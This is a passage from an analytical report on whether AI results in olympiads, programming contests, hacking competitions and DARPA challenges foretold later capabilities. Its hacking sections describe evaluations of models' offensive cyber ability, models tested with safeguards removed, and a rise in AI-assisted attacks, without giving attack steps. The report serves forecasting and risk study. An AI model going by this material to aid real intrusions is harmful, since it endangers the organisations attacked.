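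Minaiev added that OpenAI could not have solved most of the algorithm problems six months earlier. If so, the ability appeared between two yearly finals, and the public gained access to it around the time the contest demonstrated it.

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, had already signaled this sharp rise in mathematical ability before the summer's contests. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026. By the time Claude Fable 5 came out, the scores were about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 88% for Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.6 was still in development at that point.

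Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on June 9, before the 2026 IMO, which ended on July 20. Four days after the olympiad ended, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for another model still described Fable 5 as the company's most capable general-access model. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a rerun in which Fable 5 completed all six problems in Anthropic's ordinary coding agent. A proof received no marks if it left any essential step unproved. A different AI model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

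| Contest result | Public match | Lead time | Weak point of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO silver level, July 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with a harness, by July 2025 | Up to 12 months | Different problems, and the 2025 set was unusually easy apart from one |
| IMO gold level, July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with a harness | Below zero | The researchers had seen the problems |
| IMO gold level, July 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, December 2025 | 4 to 5 months | The problems had been public for months |
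| IOI gold level, August 2025 | Open model with a harness, October 2025 | About 2 months | The date is that of the paper, not of the model |
| ICPC, 11 of 12, September 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | −4 weeks | An unreleased model chose the submissions |
| AtCoder algorithm win, summer 2026 | GPT-5.6, same week | About zero | "Comparable" is OpenAI's description |
| IMO full marks, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | About −5 weeks | Rerun after the contest |

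The lead times shrank over the two years from perhaps a year to nothing, probably because developers began entering systems that were closer to release. AlphaProof was a research system that Google never put on sale, so the public had to wait for general models to catch up with it. OpenAI's 2025 entries were experimental but general-purpose. Its 2026 AtCoder entry was close to a finished product, so the contest gave little notice of the release.

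### Full marks for a few dollars

After the 2026 IMO, Cline, which makes a coding agent, tested how cheaply public models could solve the problems. Its report, *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), lists a perfect 42 for GPT-5.6 Sol at $3.23 and 41 for Claude Fable 5 at $17.20. Kimi K3, an open model from China, scored 35 for $5.13. DeepSeek V4 Flash, also open and much smaller, scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff, for 12 cents. Cline gave each model the problem, one instruction and a tool for submitting its answer.

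Those prices cover only the best run on each problem, as do the scores, although Cline made several attempts with every model. Cline also used AI models as graders, and NVIDIA's experience suggests that such graders are too generous. Before the official results, NVIDIA's own verifier gave its IMO submission about 32 points, and a separate jury of models later gave it about the same. The human graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from what Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot: on problems 3 and 6, both sets of AI graders gave too much credit to proofs that earned only one point each.

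DeepSeek V4 Flash would lose its medal if its score were two points lower, and a grading error of that size is more likely because nine of its 30 points were partial credit. The perfect score is much more reliable. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems as Lean proofs, which a computer checked. It used a harness that pairs a model that writes solutions with another that reviews them. Kimi K3 also solved all six with this harness, and both models scored 600 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems. NVIDIA's system had scored 535.4 in the live contest, so the contest understated what public models could do that summer.

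These results partly support the latent-ability view. A better harness can recover much of a model's hidden ability, but some problems still require a better model. In the AutoFyn tests, a better harness raised GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, from 20.7 points to 32.0 on the same IMO paper, but the weaker models failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs, with either of two agent harnesses. NVIDIA found a similar pattern when it let its IMO system keep running after the contest. Eight hours and 25 minutes into the search, the system produced a better answer to problem 6, which independent mathematicians gave four of seven points, but its answer to problem 3 never improved.

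### What the 2025 gold medals revealed

Greg Burnham claims that the 2025 IMO taught observers little, and he bases this mainly on how hard its problems were. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems on a scale called MOHS. His ratings for the 2025 problems ranged from 5 for the easiest to 50 for the hardest. In an article for Epoch AI, Burnham compares those ratings with the AI solutions.

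| Problem | Rating | Burnham's view of the problem | How the gold-medal models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Easy once you have one insight | Solved, with a lot of algebra in place of geometry |
| 2 | 20 | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Doing the obvious thing works | Solved in the same way as humans |
| 4 | 15 | Straightforward, with many cases | Solved in the same way as humans |
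| 5 | 15 | Doing the obvious thing works | Solved in the same way as humans |
| 6 | 50 | Very hard; needs creativity and abstraction | No correct answer |

An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. This one had five problems rated 25 or below for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was one of only three problems in that period rated 50.

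AI systems had already solved problems harder than the first five, which were rated 25 or lower. Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 on the USA Mathematical Olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Solving the first five therefore showed no new ability, and failing the problem rated 50 ruled out only extremely fast progress. The results placed AI's ability somewhere between 25 and 50. Burnham could not tell whether general language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because the exam had no problem rated near 40.

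Burnham also looked at the solutions for signs of insight. The easiest problem was the most interesting. It asks about lines that cover a triangle of points, and a human can see that removing a line along one side leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. The gold-medal models proved this with paragraphs of algebra. Burnham guessed that they lacked spatial intuition and made up for it by thinking longer. No public model in MathArena's test solved the easiest problem, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one rated 25 when it had four tries.

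Later evidence supports the criticism of the exam. Huang and Yang's rerun showed that older models could solve the same five problems, and the AutoFyn and Cline reruns show that a better-balanced exam can reveal much more. At the 2026 IMO, the median student scored zero on both problem 3 and problem 6. In Cline's test, Fable 5 scored 13 of 14 points on these two problems, Kimi K3 scored 10 and GLM 5.2 scored none. A forecaster could rank models by those results, which the 2025 exam did not allow.

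The models behind the 2025 medals may still have been more than slightly better than earlier ones. Burnham wrote only that the exam could not reveal any new abilities they had. Within weeks, there were signs of such abilities elsewhere. OpenAI's model, unmodified, placed near the top of a programming olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's harness had matched Google's gold-medal system on the exam, but it scored far lower on Google's harder set of proofs.

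Burnham advised looking to other evaluations for evidence of abilities beyond medium-difficulty olympiad problems. That was good advice for the next year, when FrontierMath scores rose before contest results did. But a reader who took "incremental progress" as a forecast would have been wrong, since within 12 months public models could solve an entire IMO paper.

### From olympiad gold to open problems

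Mathematicians care much more about new theorems than about olympiads, and AI systems began proving them in 2026. In October of that year, Zhang and colleagues cited OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, with a proof formalised in Lean. The problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, is whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Zhang and colleagues also cited Aletheia, an AI agent that on its own answered four open questions from a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

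The Navier–Stokes proof came at most 15 months after the gold medals of July 2025. If the medals were an early warning of AI that could do serious research mathematics, the lead time was long, and far longer than the time between the medals and the release of public olympiad-level models.

But the order of events is only weak evidence that the medals gave a warning. Open problems can occupy specialists for decades, so AI was always likely to solve the much shorter olympiad problems first. AI could do school arithmetic even earlier, and that was not a warning of its work on Navier–Stokes. The medals would count as a warning only if someone in July 2025 had a reason to expect that AI would go on to solve open problems, and some idea of how soon.

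The 2025 IMO gave fair reason to expect that AI would contribute to research. OpenAI's Noam Brown noted that the company's o1 model worked on a problem for seconds, its Deep Research tool for minutes, and its IMO model for hours. He expected that time to keep growing and argued that even a small advantage over humans could bring major scientific progress. The models had also learned to write long proofs without gaps, even with no computer checking them. This was the only advance Burnham credited to the 2025 IMO, and it matters even more in research than in an olympiad.

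The olympiad methods also carried over to research. Aletheia runs on Gemini Deep Think, the line of models that won Google's gold medal. Moshkov and colleagues describe Aletheia as writing, checking and revising its proofs, much as Huang and Yang's olympiad harness does. So the olympiad and Erdős results partly share a cause, and a forecaster who had studied how the medals were won could reasonably have expected research results next.

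The scores did not indicate when a breakthrough in research would come. The rise from four solved problems to five was as consistent with a breakthrough in 2026 as with one in 2032. Anyone who had treated the 2024 silver medal as a one-year warning would have raised a false alarm, because no AI proof of a famous open problem followed within the next year. Daniel Litt's 2025 list of obstacles to AI research in mathematics was a sensible reading of the same evidence, but AI overcame those obstacles faster than the list suggested.

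By the time the research results arrived, the IMO could no longer measure progress among the best models, because they had reached its maximum score of 42. A model that achieved this score for three dollars might have been close to solving a Millennium problem or far from it. Some other tests could still measure improvement. Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems to be proved in Lean, had 304 problems in the autumn of 2026. GPT-5.6 officially solved 112 of them, and Zhang and colleagues' harness raised this to 251.

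### From contest programming to software work

The interval in programming looks similar, at about 15 months. OpenAI reached gold level at the IOI in August 2025. In November 2026 the evaluator METR, whose tasks are mostly software work, reported that public models could succeed half the time on checkable tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. This adds little independent confirmation, because many of the same models and training methods produced both the mathematical and the programming results.

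Contest programming also resembles software work less than olympiad proofs resemble research proofs. An IOI problem comes with a complete specification and hidden tests that check whether the program is correct, whereas a working programmer often starts with a vague request and a lot of other people's code. AtCoder's heuristic final is somewhat closer to software work, since it rewards hours of steady improvement and has no perfect answer. In 2025, OpenAI's model worked on it alone for ten hours and led for most of that time, until Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. At the time, a run that long was a better indication of ability on long software tasks than any score on short puzzles. Even so, AtCoder's task came with a numerical score to improve, which most software jobs lack.

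A gold-level score on IOI problems can be weak evidence of a jump in AI ability, as NVIDIA's smaller IOI model shows. Ficek and colleagues began with Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses only three billion of its parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time and scored 130 of 600 points on the 2025 IOI problems. They trained it on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a stronger model, then by trial and error on problems with automatic tests, which brought the score to 291. When they also let it submit programs, see which parts earned marks and try again, it scored 468, well above the gold threshold of 438.3. They warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming.

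Among programming contests, this result is the strongest support for the view that contests measure puzzle-solving rather than broader ability. Someone who knew only that a small open model had achieved a gold-medal result might have expected cheap, capable AI software engineers to follow, but the developers had built the model specifically for contests.

OpenAI's IOI medal was more informative because nobody had trained the model for that contest. Tworek said that the same reinforcement learning system, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, was behind three of the company's July 2025 announcements: the IMO score, second place at AtCoder and ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. ChatGPT agent used an earlier version of the system with an older base model, so the training method was already in a product when the contest results came out. One general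 method worked on proofs, programs and office tasks, which was the useful news for forecasters that month. They learned this from OpenAI's description of the system and could not have inferred it from the scores alone.

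## Hacking competitions

In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude beat most competitors at hacking contests for students and hobbyists, then solved no puzzles at two contests for experts. About a year later, Anthropic decided that a new Claude model was too good at hacking for general release, and by the autumn of 2026 software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws.

### Claude's seven contests in 2025

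| Date (2025) | Contest | Usual entrants | Claude's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 8 | Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, western US qualifier | College teams | 10th of 28 |
| March 7–17 | picoCTF | Mainly high-school students | 32 of 41 puzzles; 297th of 10,460 |
| March 14–16 | Hack The Box, AI vs. Humans | Enthusiasts and AI agents | 19 of 20 puzzles; 30th of 161 |
| March 28 | Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, western US regional | College teams that had qualified | 6th of 9 |
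| April 4 | PlaidCTF | Experts | No puzzles |
| April 12–14 | DEF CON qualifier | Leading experts | No puzzles |
| June 24–26 | Airbnb's invitational | Teams from technology companies | 15 of 30 puzzles; 39th of about 180 |

Claude's results depended mostly on how hard the contest was. At picoCTF, it finished in the top 3% of registered teams, or the top 5% excluding the roughly 3,900 teams that solved nothing. At the contest run by Hack The Box, a hacking training company, Claude failed only one puzzle. The other AI teams failed it too, and Anthropic reports that only about 14% of the human teams solved it. At PlaidCTF, about 70% of the teams did no better than Claude.

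The Airbnb contest showed the limit of Claude's ability most clearly. Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour and was in fourth place. In the remaining two days it solved two more, and 35 teams overtook it. It was extremely fast at the easier puzzles but could do almost nothing with the harder ones, even with much more time. Its final ranking was moderately good and didn't show this difference.

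In the two defence contests, student teams keep a network running while the organisers attack it. Claude did respectably, but the attackers went easier on it in the qualifier, and in the regional it did not have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras, as the students did.

These contests also showed that Claude had trouble with long tasks. One server displayed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish pictures filled up Claude's working memory, the software summarised them for a fresh copy of Claude, and the fresh copy lost track of the login task. In the qualifier, Claude eventually drifted into philosophical musing and stopped working on the task. A forecaster who saw these failures could have watched for an AI agent that could keep working on one attack for many hours.

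Anthropic concluded that AI could soon help attackers exploit basic flaws automatically, while the best human teams remained ahead on the hardest problems. The company had recently banned a user with limited coding skills who was already using Claude to develop malware.

### Palisade's estimate of one hour

Petrov and Volkov organised the AI side of the Hack The Box contest that Claude entered in March 2025, so their report and Anthropic's partly cover the same event. To make it easy for AI teams to take part in the 48-hour contest, they chose puzzles that contestants could solve on their own computers, without connecting to another machine. The best agent came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one puzzle. The fastest human teams kept up with the agents, and their members explained that they were experienced players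 who already knew the standard methods.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, began five days later, with 62 puzzles and 8,129 human teams. The agent that had come 20th in the first contest solved 20 puzzles and finished 859th. Palisade's version of Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding agent, solved five of the 62, after solving 19 of 20 in the first contest. About two thirds of the new puzzles required contestants to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not designed its harness for that. An observer who did not know this could have mistaken the result for a limit of the model.

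Petrov and Volkov used the results to estimate how long a task AI could complete, measured by the time people take to do it. Hack The Box records the time between a contestant first opening a puzzle's files and submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov compared the median human time for each puzzle with whether AI solved it, and found that AI had an even chance of solving puzzles that took people about an hour. The estimate stayed at the same order of magnitude when they counted only the better human teams.

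The human times are rough. The recorded times for hard puzzles come only from people who succeeded, because a contestant who gives up never submits a flag. They also include any time contestants spent sleeping or working on something else. Still, hours are a more useful measure than rank, because they don't depend on how many beginners signed up, and other researchers have measured later models in the same unit.

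### Agents against students

In November 2025, Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest gave the same 36 puzzles to human-only teams and teams using AI. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best AI teams were three to four times faster than the best human teams, but a human team solved all 36 puzzles and the best AI team solved 32.

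*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-hour contest at William & Mary, a US university, with 95 participants and 17 new puzzles. Two or three of the puzzles were nearly as hard as those at DEF CON. During the event, the researchers also ran four agents, working alone, on the same puzzles. They tested each agent with three Claude models, for a total of 12 combinations.

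The best combination solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and used less than $100 of computing. The second-best was plain Claude Code, which would have come third. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became publicly available at the end of September 2025.

Scores depended heavily on both the model and the harness. The winning agent's score fell from 4,900 to 1,100 when it used the weakest model. Another agent solved only three puzzles with the strongest model but a more restrictive harness. The two best agents could install tools and type commands freely, whereas the two specialised hacking agents were limited to a fixed set of custom tools.

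Second place slightly overstates the result. Each agent had up to three attempts at every puzzle, and the rank is for the best of 12 combinations, which nobody could have picked with certainty beforehand. On the other hand, many of the human contestants had an AI assistant.

Tang and colleagues surveyed 41 of those contestants, who on average expected less of AI after the contest than before. They complained of faulty reasoning, invented details and refusals on safety grounds. Yet agents running the same family of models outscored most of the human teams. The researchers attributed much of the difference to how people wrote their requests and what information they left out. So even someone using AI in a contest could badly misjudge its abilities.

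Afterwards, the best agent's developers had it retry the five problems it had failed, with occasional hints. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, above every human team. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a computer with no screen. A person told it to examine the program's code instead.

### The expert contests of 2026

AI did not reach expert level in every kind of puzzle at once. Macaulay and colleagues followed three kinds during the 2025–26 season:

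| Type of puzzle | When AI caught up | What AI still failed at in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | First | Puzzles needing new mathematics |
| Web applications | Still in progress | Flaws specific to one application's logic or timing |
| Binary exploitation (taking control of a compiled program) | Last, then fastest | The very hardest puzzles, such as some that attack an operating system's core |

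Cryptography puzzles come as text and code, which models have always handled well. Compiled programs were much harder for early models to read, and a contestant usually has to run them step by step in special software. AI agents overcame both obstacles once they could operate that software themselves. Players reported a sudden improvement in January and February 2026. Macaulay and colleagues link it more to larger context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) than to any one new model. Early models could hold 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, often less than a single puzzle, and by early 2026 some could hold nearly a million.

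The clearest sign of change came in the 2026 qualifiers for DiceCTF, which has some of the hardest binary puzzles of any contest. Language models solved all but one of them. A year earlier, Claude had scored zero at contests of this standard. At Insomni'hack, another well-regarded contest, the top team solved 27 of 30 puzzles using AI. Of the three it missed, one was so large that the organisers had to hand it out physically, one was a video game on a real console, and one required contestants to talk the organisers into revealing something.

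Macaulay and colleagues base this account on their own play, public discussions among players and three interviews, so it is less precise than a controlled test. Later results also count against their explanation for the remaining cryptography puzzles, which is that models recombine familiar patterns and cannot produce new mathematics. Within months, AI systems were proving long-open theorems.

In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for company teams, two teams solved every puzzle in 2024, three in 2025, and fifteen in 2026. The median solve came 26 hours into the contest in 2024 and 13.8 hours into it in 2026. Seventeen of the top 25 teams in 2026 had registered an AI agent. The increase to fifteen would meet the definition of a capability jump, but Pogorelec notes that the puzzles, entrants and tools also changed and that the data cannot separate their effects.

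The registered agents can directly account for only a little of the rise. They had 2.7% of the accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. These figures leave out people who used AI from ordinary accounts, and there may have been more of them than registered agents.

Changes in scoring have made an older series less useful for forecasting than it could have been. CSAW, a student-run security event, has held a contest for AI-assisted hacking since 2023. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first year the judges gave half the marks for "scale" and none explicitly for puzzles solved. Solved puzzles counted for 50% of the marks in 2024 and 30% in 2025, when creativity counted for half. A higher winning score would therefore be weak evidence that AI had improved.

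In July 2026 an AI agent competed for the first time in the finals of Codegate, a leading international contest in Seoul, and came 18th in the general division. A Korean news report, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), called the result disappointing and cited the view that AI still could not surpass human strategy and judgement on complex problems.

### What changed outside the contests

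Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. According to Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, Anthropic restricted the model to a small group of defensive partners because it can carry out complex attacks. The restricted-access programme is called Project Glasswing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, independently examined Claude Mythos Preview. AISI uses capture-the-flag puzzles and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model had solved any of them.

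The Last Ones range has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the test did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

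Other models followed quickly. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete a range. In May, AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed a second range, which the April version had failed to complete, in three of ten.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The evidence was less clear on whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws in practice.

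Meanwhile, the number of known security flaws rose steeply. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed over a thousand flaws in one month.

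Attacks increased later than patches did. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. Many attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

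AISI also built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design and build, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

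AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers would not have had the same success. Constantin also lists a misconfiguration as a caveat. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reached a more limited conclusion about the earlier model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

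### Which results gave warning

The lead times below use two events from 2026 as deployment dates: the announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7 and the rise in AI-assisted attacks, which this report counts from the start of September.

| Contest result | Lead time to Mythos Preview | Lead time to the rise in attacks | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 at Hack The Box, March 2025 | Nearly 13 months | Over 17 months | AI can exploit basic flaws quickly |
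| Zero at PlaidCTF and DEF CON, April 2025 | 12 months | About 17 months | Expert hacking is out of reach |
| Fast start and stall at Airbnb, June 2025 | 9 months | 14 months | AI is fast up to a clear limit |
| Human team beats AI at NeuroGrid, November 2025 | About 5 months | About 10 months | The best people are still ahead |
| Players report a sudden improvement, January–February 2026 | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 8 months | AI is reaching expert level |
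| 18th at Codegate, July 2026 | −3 to −4 months | About 1 month | AI is a middling finalist |

The early successes at easier contests gave the best warning. Anthropic inferred from them that attackers would soon automate the exploitation of basic flaws, and in late 2026 the NCSC described such attacks. Petrov and Volkov published their results in May 2025, so even an outsider who had to wait for their paper had over 15 months, which is long enough to replace many weak passwords and outdated programs.

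The contest showed that ordinary AI tools could do this work at a time when many people in security did not believe it. This was an early warning about how the tools could be used. The lead time was about zero when measured to the date the ability became available, because Claude Code, an ordinary product, already had it.

The scores of zero were accurate, but they did not show that expert ability was years away. In AISI's tests, too, no model had solved an expert-level puzzle before that month. When a contest is too hard for an AI system, the system scores zero whether it is far from solving the puzzles or close. If an AI agent has a 5% chance of solving each puzzle in a 20-puzzle contest, it will score zero about 36% of the time. If one improvement raises that chance to 50%, it will solve about ten.

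Most of the human teams at PlaidCTF also scored zero, so a forecaster could not tell from the results whether Claude was better or worse than the typical entrant. In the easier contests, a forecaster could track over time how many of the mid-difficulty puzzles AI solved, how long people needed for them, and where AI stopped. In the Airbnb contest it stopped about halfway through the puzzles, and a forecaster could have seen progress past that point at the next comparable contest.

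Even the most useful measurement from the contests did not show how fast AI was improving. In March 2025 Palisade estimated that AI could complete tasks requiring up to about one hour of human work. In May 2026 Mythos Preview completed a 20-hour attack more often than not. A forecaster would have needed the growth rate to predict this. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. By May 2026, one hour would have grown to a little over three hours at the first rate and a little over seven at the second. Both projections fall far short of 20 hours, though the comparison is loose because the attack was a single task rather than a set of puzzles.

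By the spring of 2026, results in the expert contests clearly showed the change, but they gave little advance warning. Players noticed the improvement one to three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was not for sale, so they were using models already on the market, and the solves at DiceCTF showed the strength of those models. The solves also came some months before the record repairs and attacks. However, the news was slow to reach people other than the players. The account by Macaulay and colleagues appeared in July, three months after Mythos Preview became public knowledge.

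NeuroGrid's results took longer to reach readers. Pogorelec reported in late August 2026 that the best human team "still" beat the best AI team, but the contest had taken place nine months earlier. The result was accurate when Hack The Box collected it, though AI systems had completed AISI's first two ranges by the time most readers saw it.

Capture-the-flag results could not have warned directly of the surge in recorded flaws, because the surge came from flaws that nobody had planted, in software people already relied on. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was closer to this work, because its teams searched real software. Epoch AI's review similarly found clearer evidence of improvement in exploiting flaws than in finding them. This supports part of the argument that AI agents had become specialists in contest puzzles, but the argument's main prediction failed, because the companies whose models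 had become good at puzzles soon had models that could attack whole networks.

### Why an agent came only 18th at Codegate

An agent finished 18th in the Codegate finals on July 23 and 24, although two companies' models had already completed a 20-hour simulated attack by then. Several differences between the contest and the tests help to explain this apparent inconsistency.

The agent competed against people who also used AI. 유 reports that clever combinations of several AI models decided who won. The agent's rank therefore measures how an AI working alone did against experts who had similar tools and could correct them. In the earlier William & Mary contest, a few human hints moved an agent from second place to first.

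The strongest models were also closed to most contestants. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to its partners, and OpenAI was still developing Astra. About two weeks after Codegate, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability, the company's highest level of concern. The tests behind this decision had taken place within the previous few days. Codegate could not have revealed this ability because only OpenAI had the model.

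Contestants who use public models also face safeguards. Safety refusals were among the main frustrations at William & Mary, whereas AISI tests some models with safeguards removed. This gap will tend to grow as developers add protections to their best hacking models. A public contest will then show what an ordinary customer can do with a model, but may badly understate what the developer, or a thief with a copy, could do.

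A contest also gives an entrant less time and fewer attempts. In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, but it failed in seven of its ten attempts. With only one attempt at a contest, it would probably have failed. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, which would have taken nearly all of a two-day event.

Even with those allowances, the July result was a partly accurate measure of the models then on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading public model that summer, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while its successor succeeded in all 11 completed runs. Anyone who entered Codegate with a public model in July was using one much weaker at hacking than the model OpenAI had ready a few months later.

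## DARPA challenges

DARPA picks a task slightly beyond what any machine can do, sets a date for the contest, and pays people to build a machine that can do it. Olympiads and most hacking contests instead set tasks that skilled people can already do. For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes and paid much of it to teams before the final. According to NYU's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*, Trail of Bits received $2 million after the semifinal to spend a year refining its entry.

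A DARPA challenge can cause the advance it appears to predict. If a robot car crosses a desert and robot taxis appear years later, the race may have revealed an ability that was arriving anyway, or it may have trained the engineers who built the taxis. The difference matters for forecasting who else will gain the ability. An ability that was arriving anyway will probably reach rivals and criminals too, while one that depends on prize money may stay with the funded teams for some time.

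DARPA also chooses the subject. Its contests can't warn of an ability that nobody at the agency thought to ask for.

### From desert races to robot taxis

DARPA held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004, with a $1 million prize and a course of about 140 miles. No vehicle finished, and the best one covered less than eight miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won $2 million. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a closed air base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's car won.

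The 2004 Grand Challenge looked like a complete failure, but 19 months later five teams finished the full course. Claude's zero scores at expert hacking contests in 2025 were misleading in the same way.

The races helped create the industry that followed. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, joined the project and later ran it. The project became Waymo, which began charging for rides with a human safety driver near Phoenix in December 2018 and opened driverless rides to the public there in October 2020. The lead time to public driverless rides was 15 years from the first desert finish and almost 13 from the street race.

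Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. That month Waymo also opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its total to 14 cities by one count (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company does not publish its fleet sizes, but Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

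Much of the delay came from things the races did not test. The 2007 cars drove for a few hours on closed streets with no children or cyclists, but a taxi company needs cars that can handle rare events over millions of miles. It also has to buy and maintain a car for every few dozen rides a day, and it needs permission to operate. California's regulator did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides around the clock in San Francisco until August 2023, nearly three years after the Phoenix service opened.

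A forecaster who saw the 2007 race and expected driverless taxis within ten years would have raised a false alarm. The technology did arrive, but later than forecast, and city planners and taxi drivers needed to know when it would come.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016

DARPA next tried the same approach on software security. Brumley (2018) writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that the agency wanted to do for hacking what its driving contests had done for vehicles. Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, built Mayhem, the winning system.

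More than 100 groups registered, and seven reached the final on August 4, 2016. Each team's machine received programs it had never seen. Without human help, it had to find their flaws, write attacks to prove that the flaws existed, and produce repaired versions that still worked. The machines also attacked each other's copies for 96 rounds. *House Rules*, the organisers' account of the scoring, which Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) wrote, gives the score for each program in each round as a product:

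$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured how much of the program's original function and speed remained. Security was 2 if no rival's attack succeeded and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine attacked successfully. The three scores were multiplied, so a perfect round earned 4. A machine that neither patched the flawed program nor attacked a rival still earned 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if one did.

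A machine that replaced a program with a repaired version scored zero for that program in that round. If a rival attacks a program in every round, leaving it alone scores 1 point a round, while repairing it scores nothing in the first round and 2 points in each later round, so the repair puts the machine ahead only from the third round. If nobody is attacking, the repair loses 2 points. Brumley adds that when a repair slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to keep running the flawed original.

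These rules made caution a strong strategy. In *the only winning move*, the security researcher fuzyll (2016) analysed the round-by-round data and found that a machine that did nothing would have come third.

| Entrant | Total score |
|---|---|
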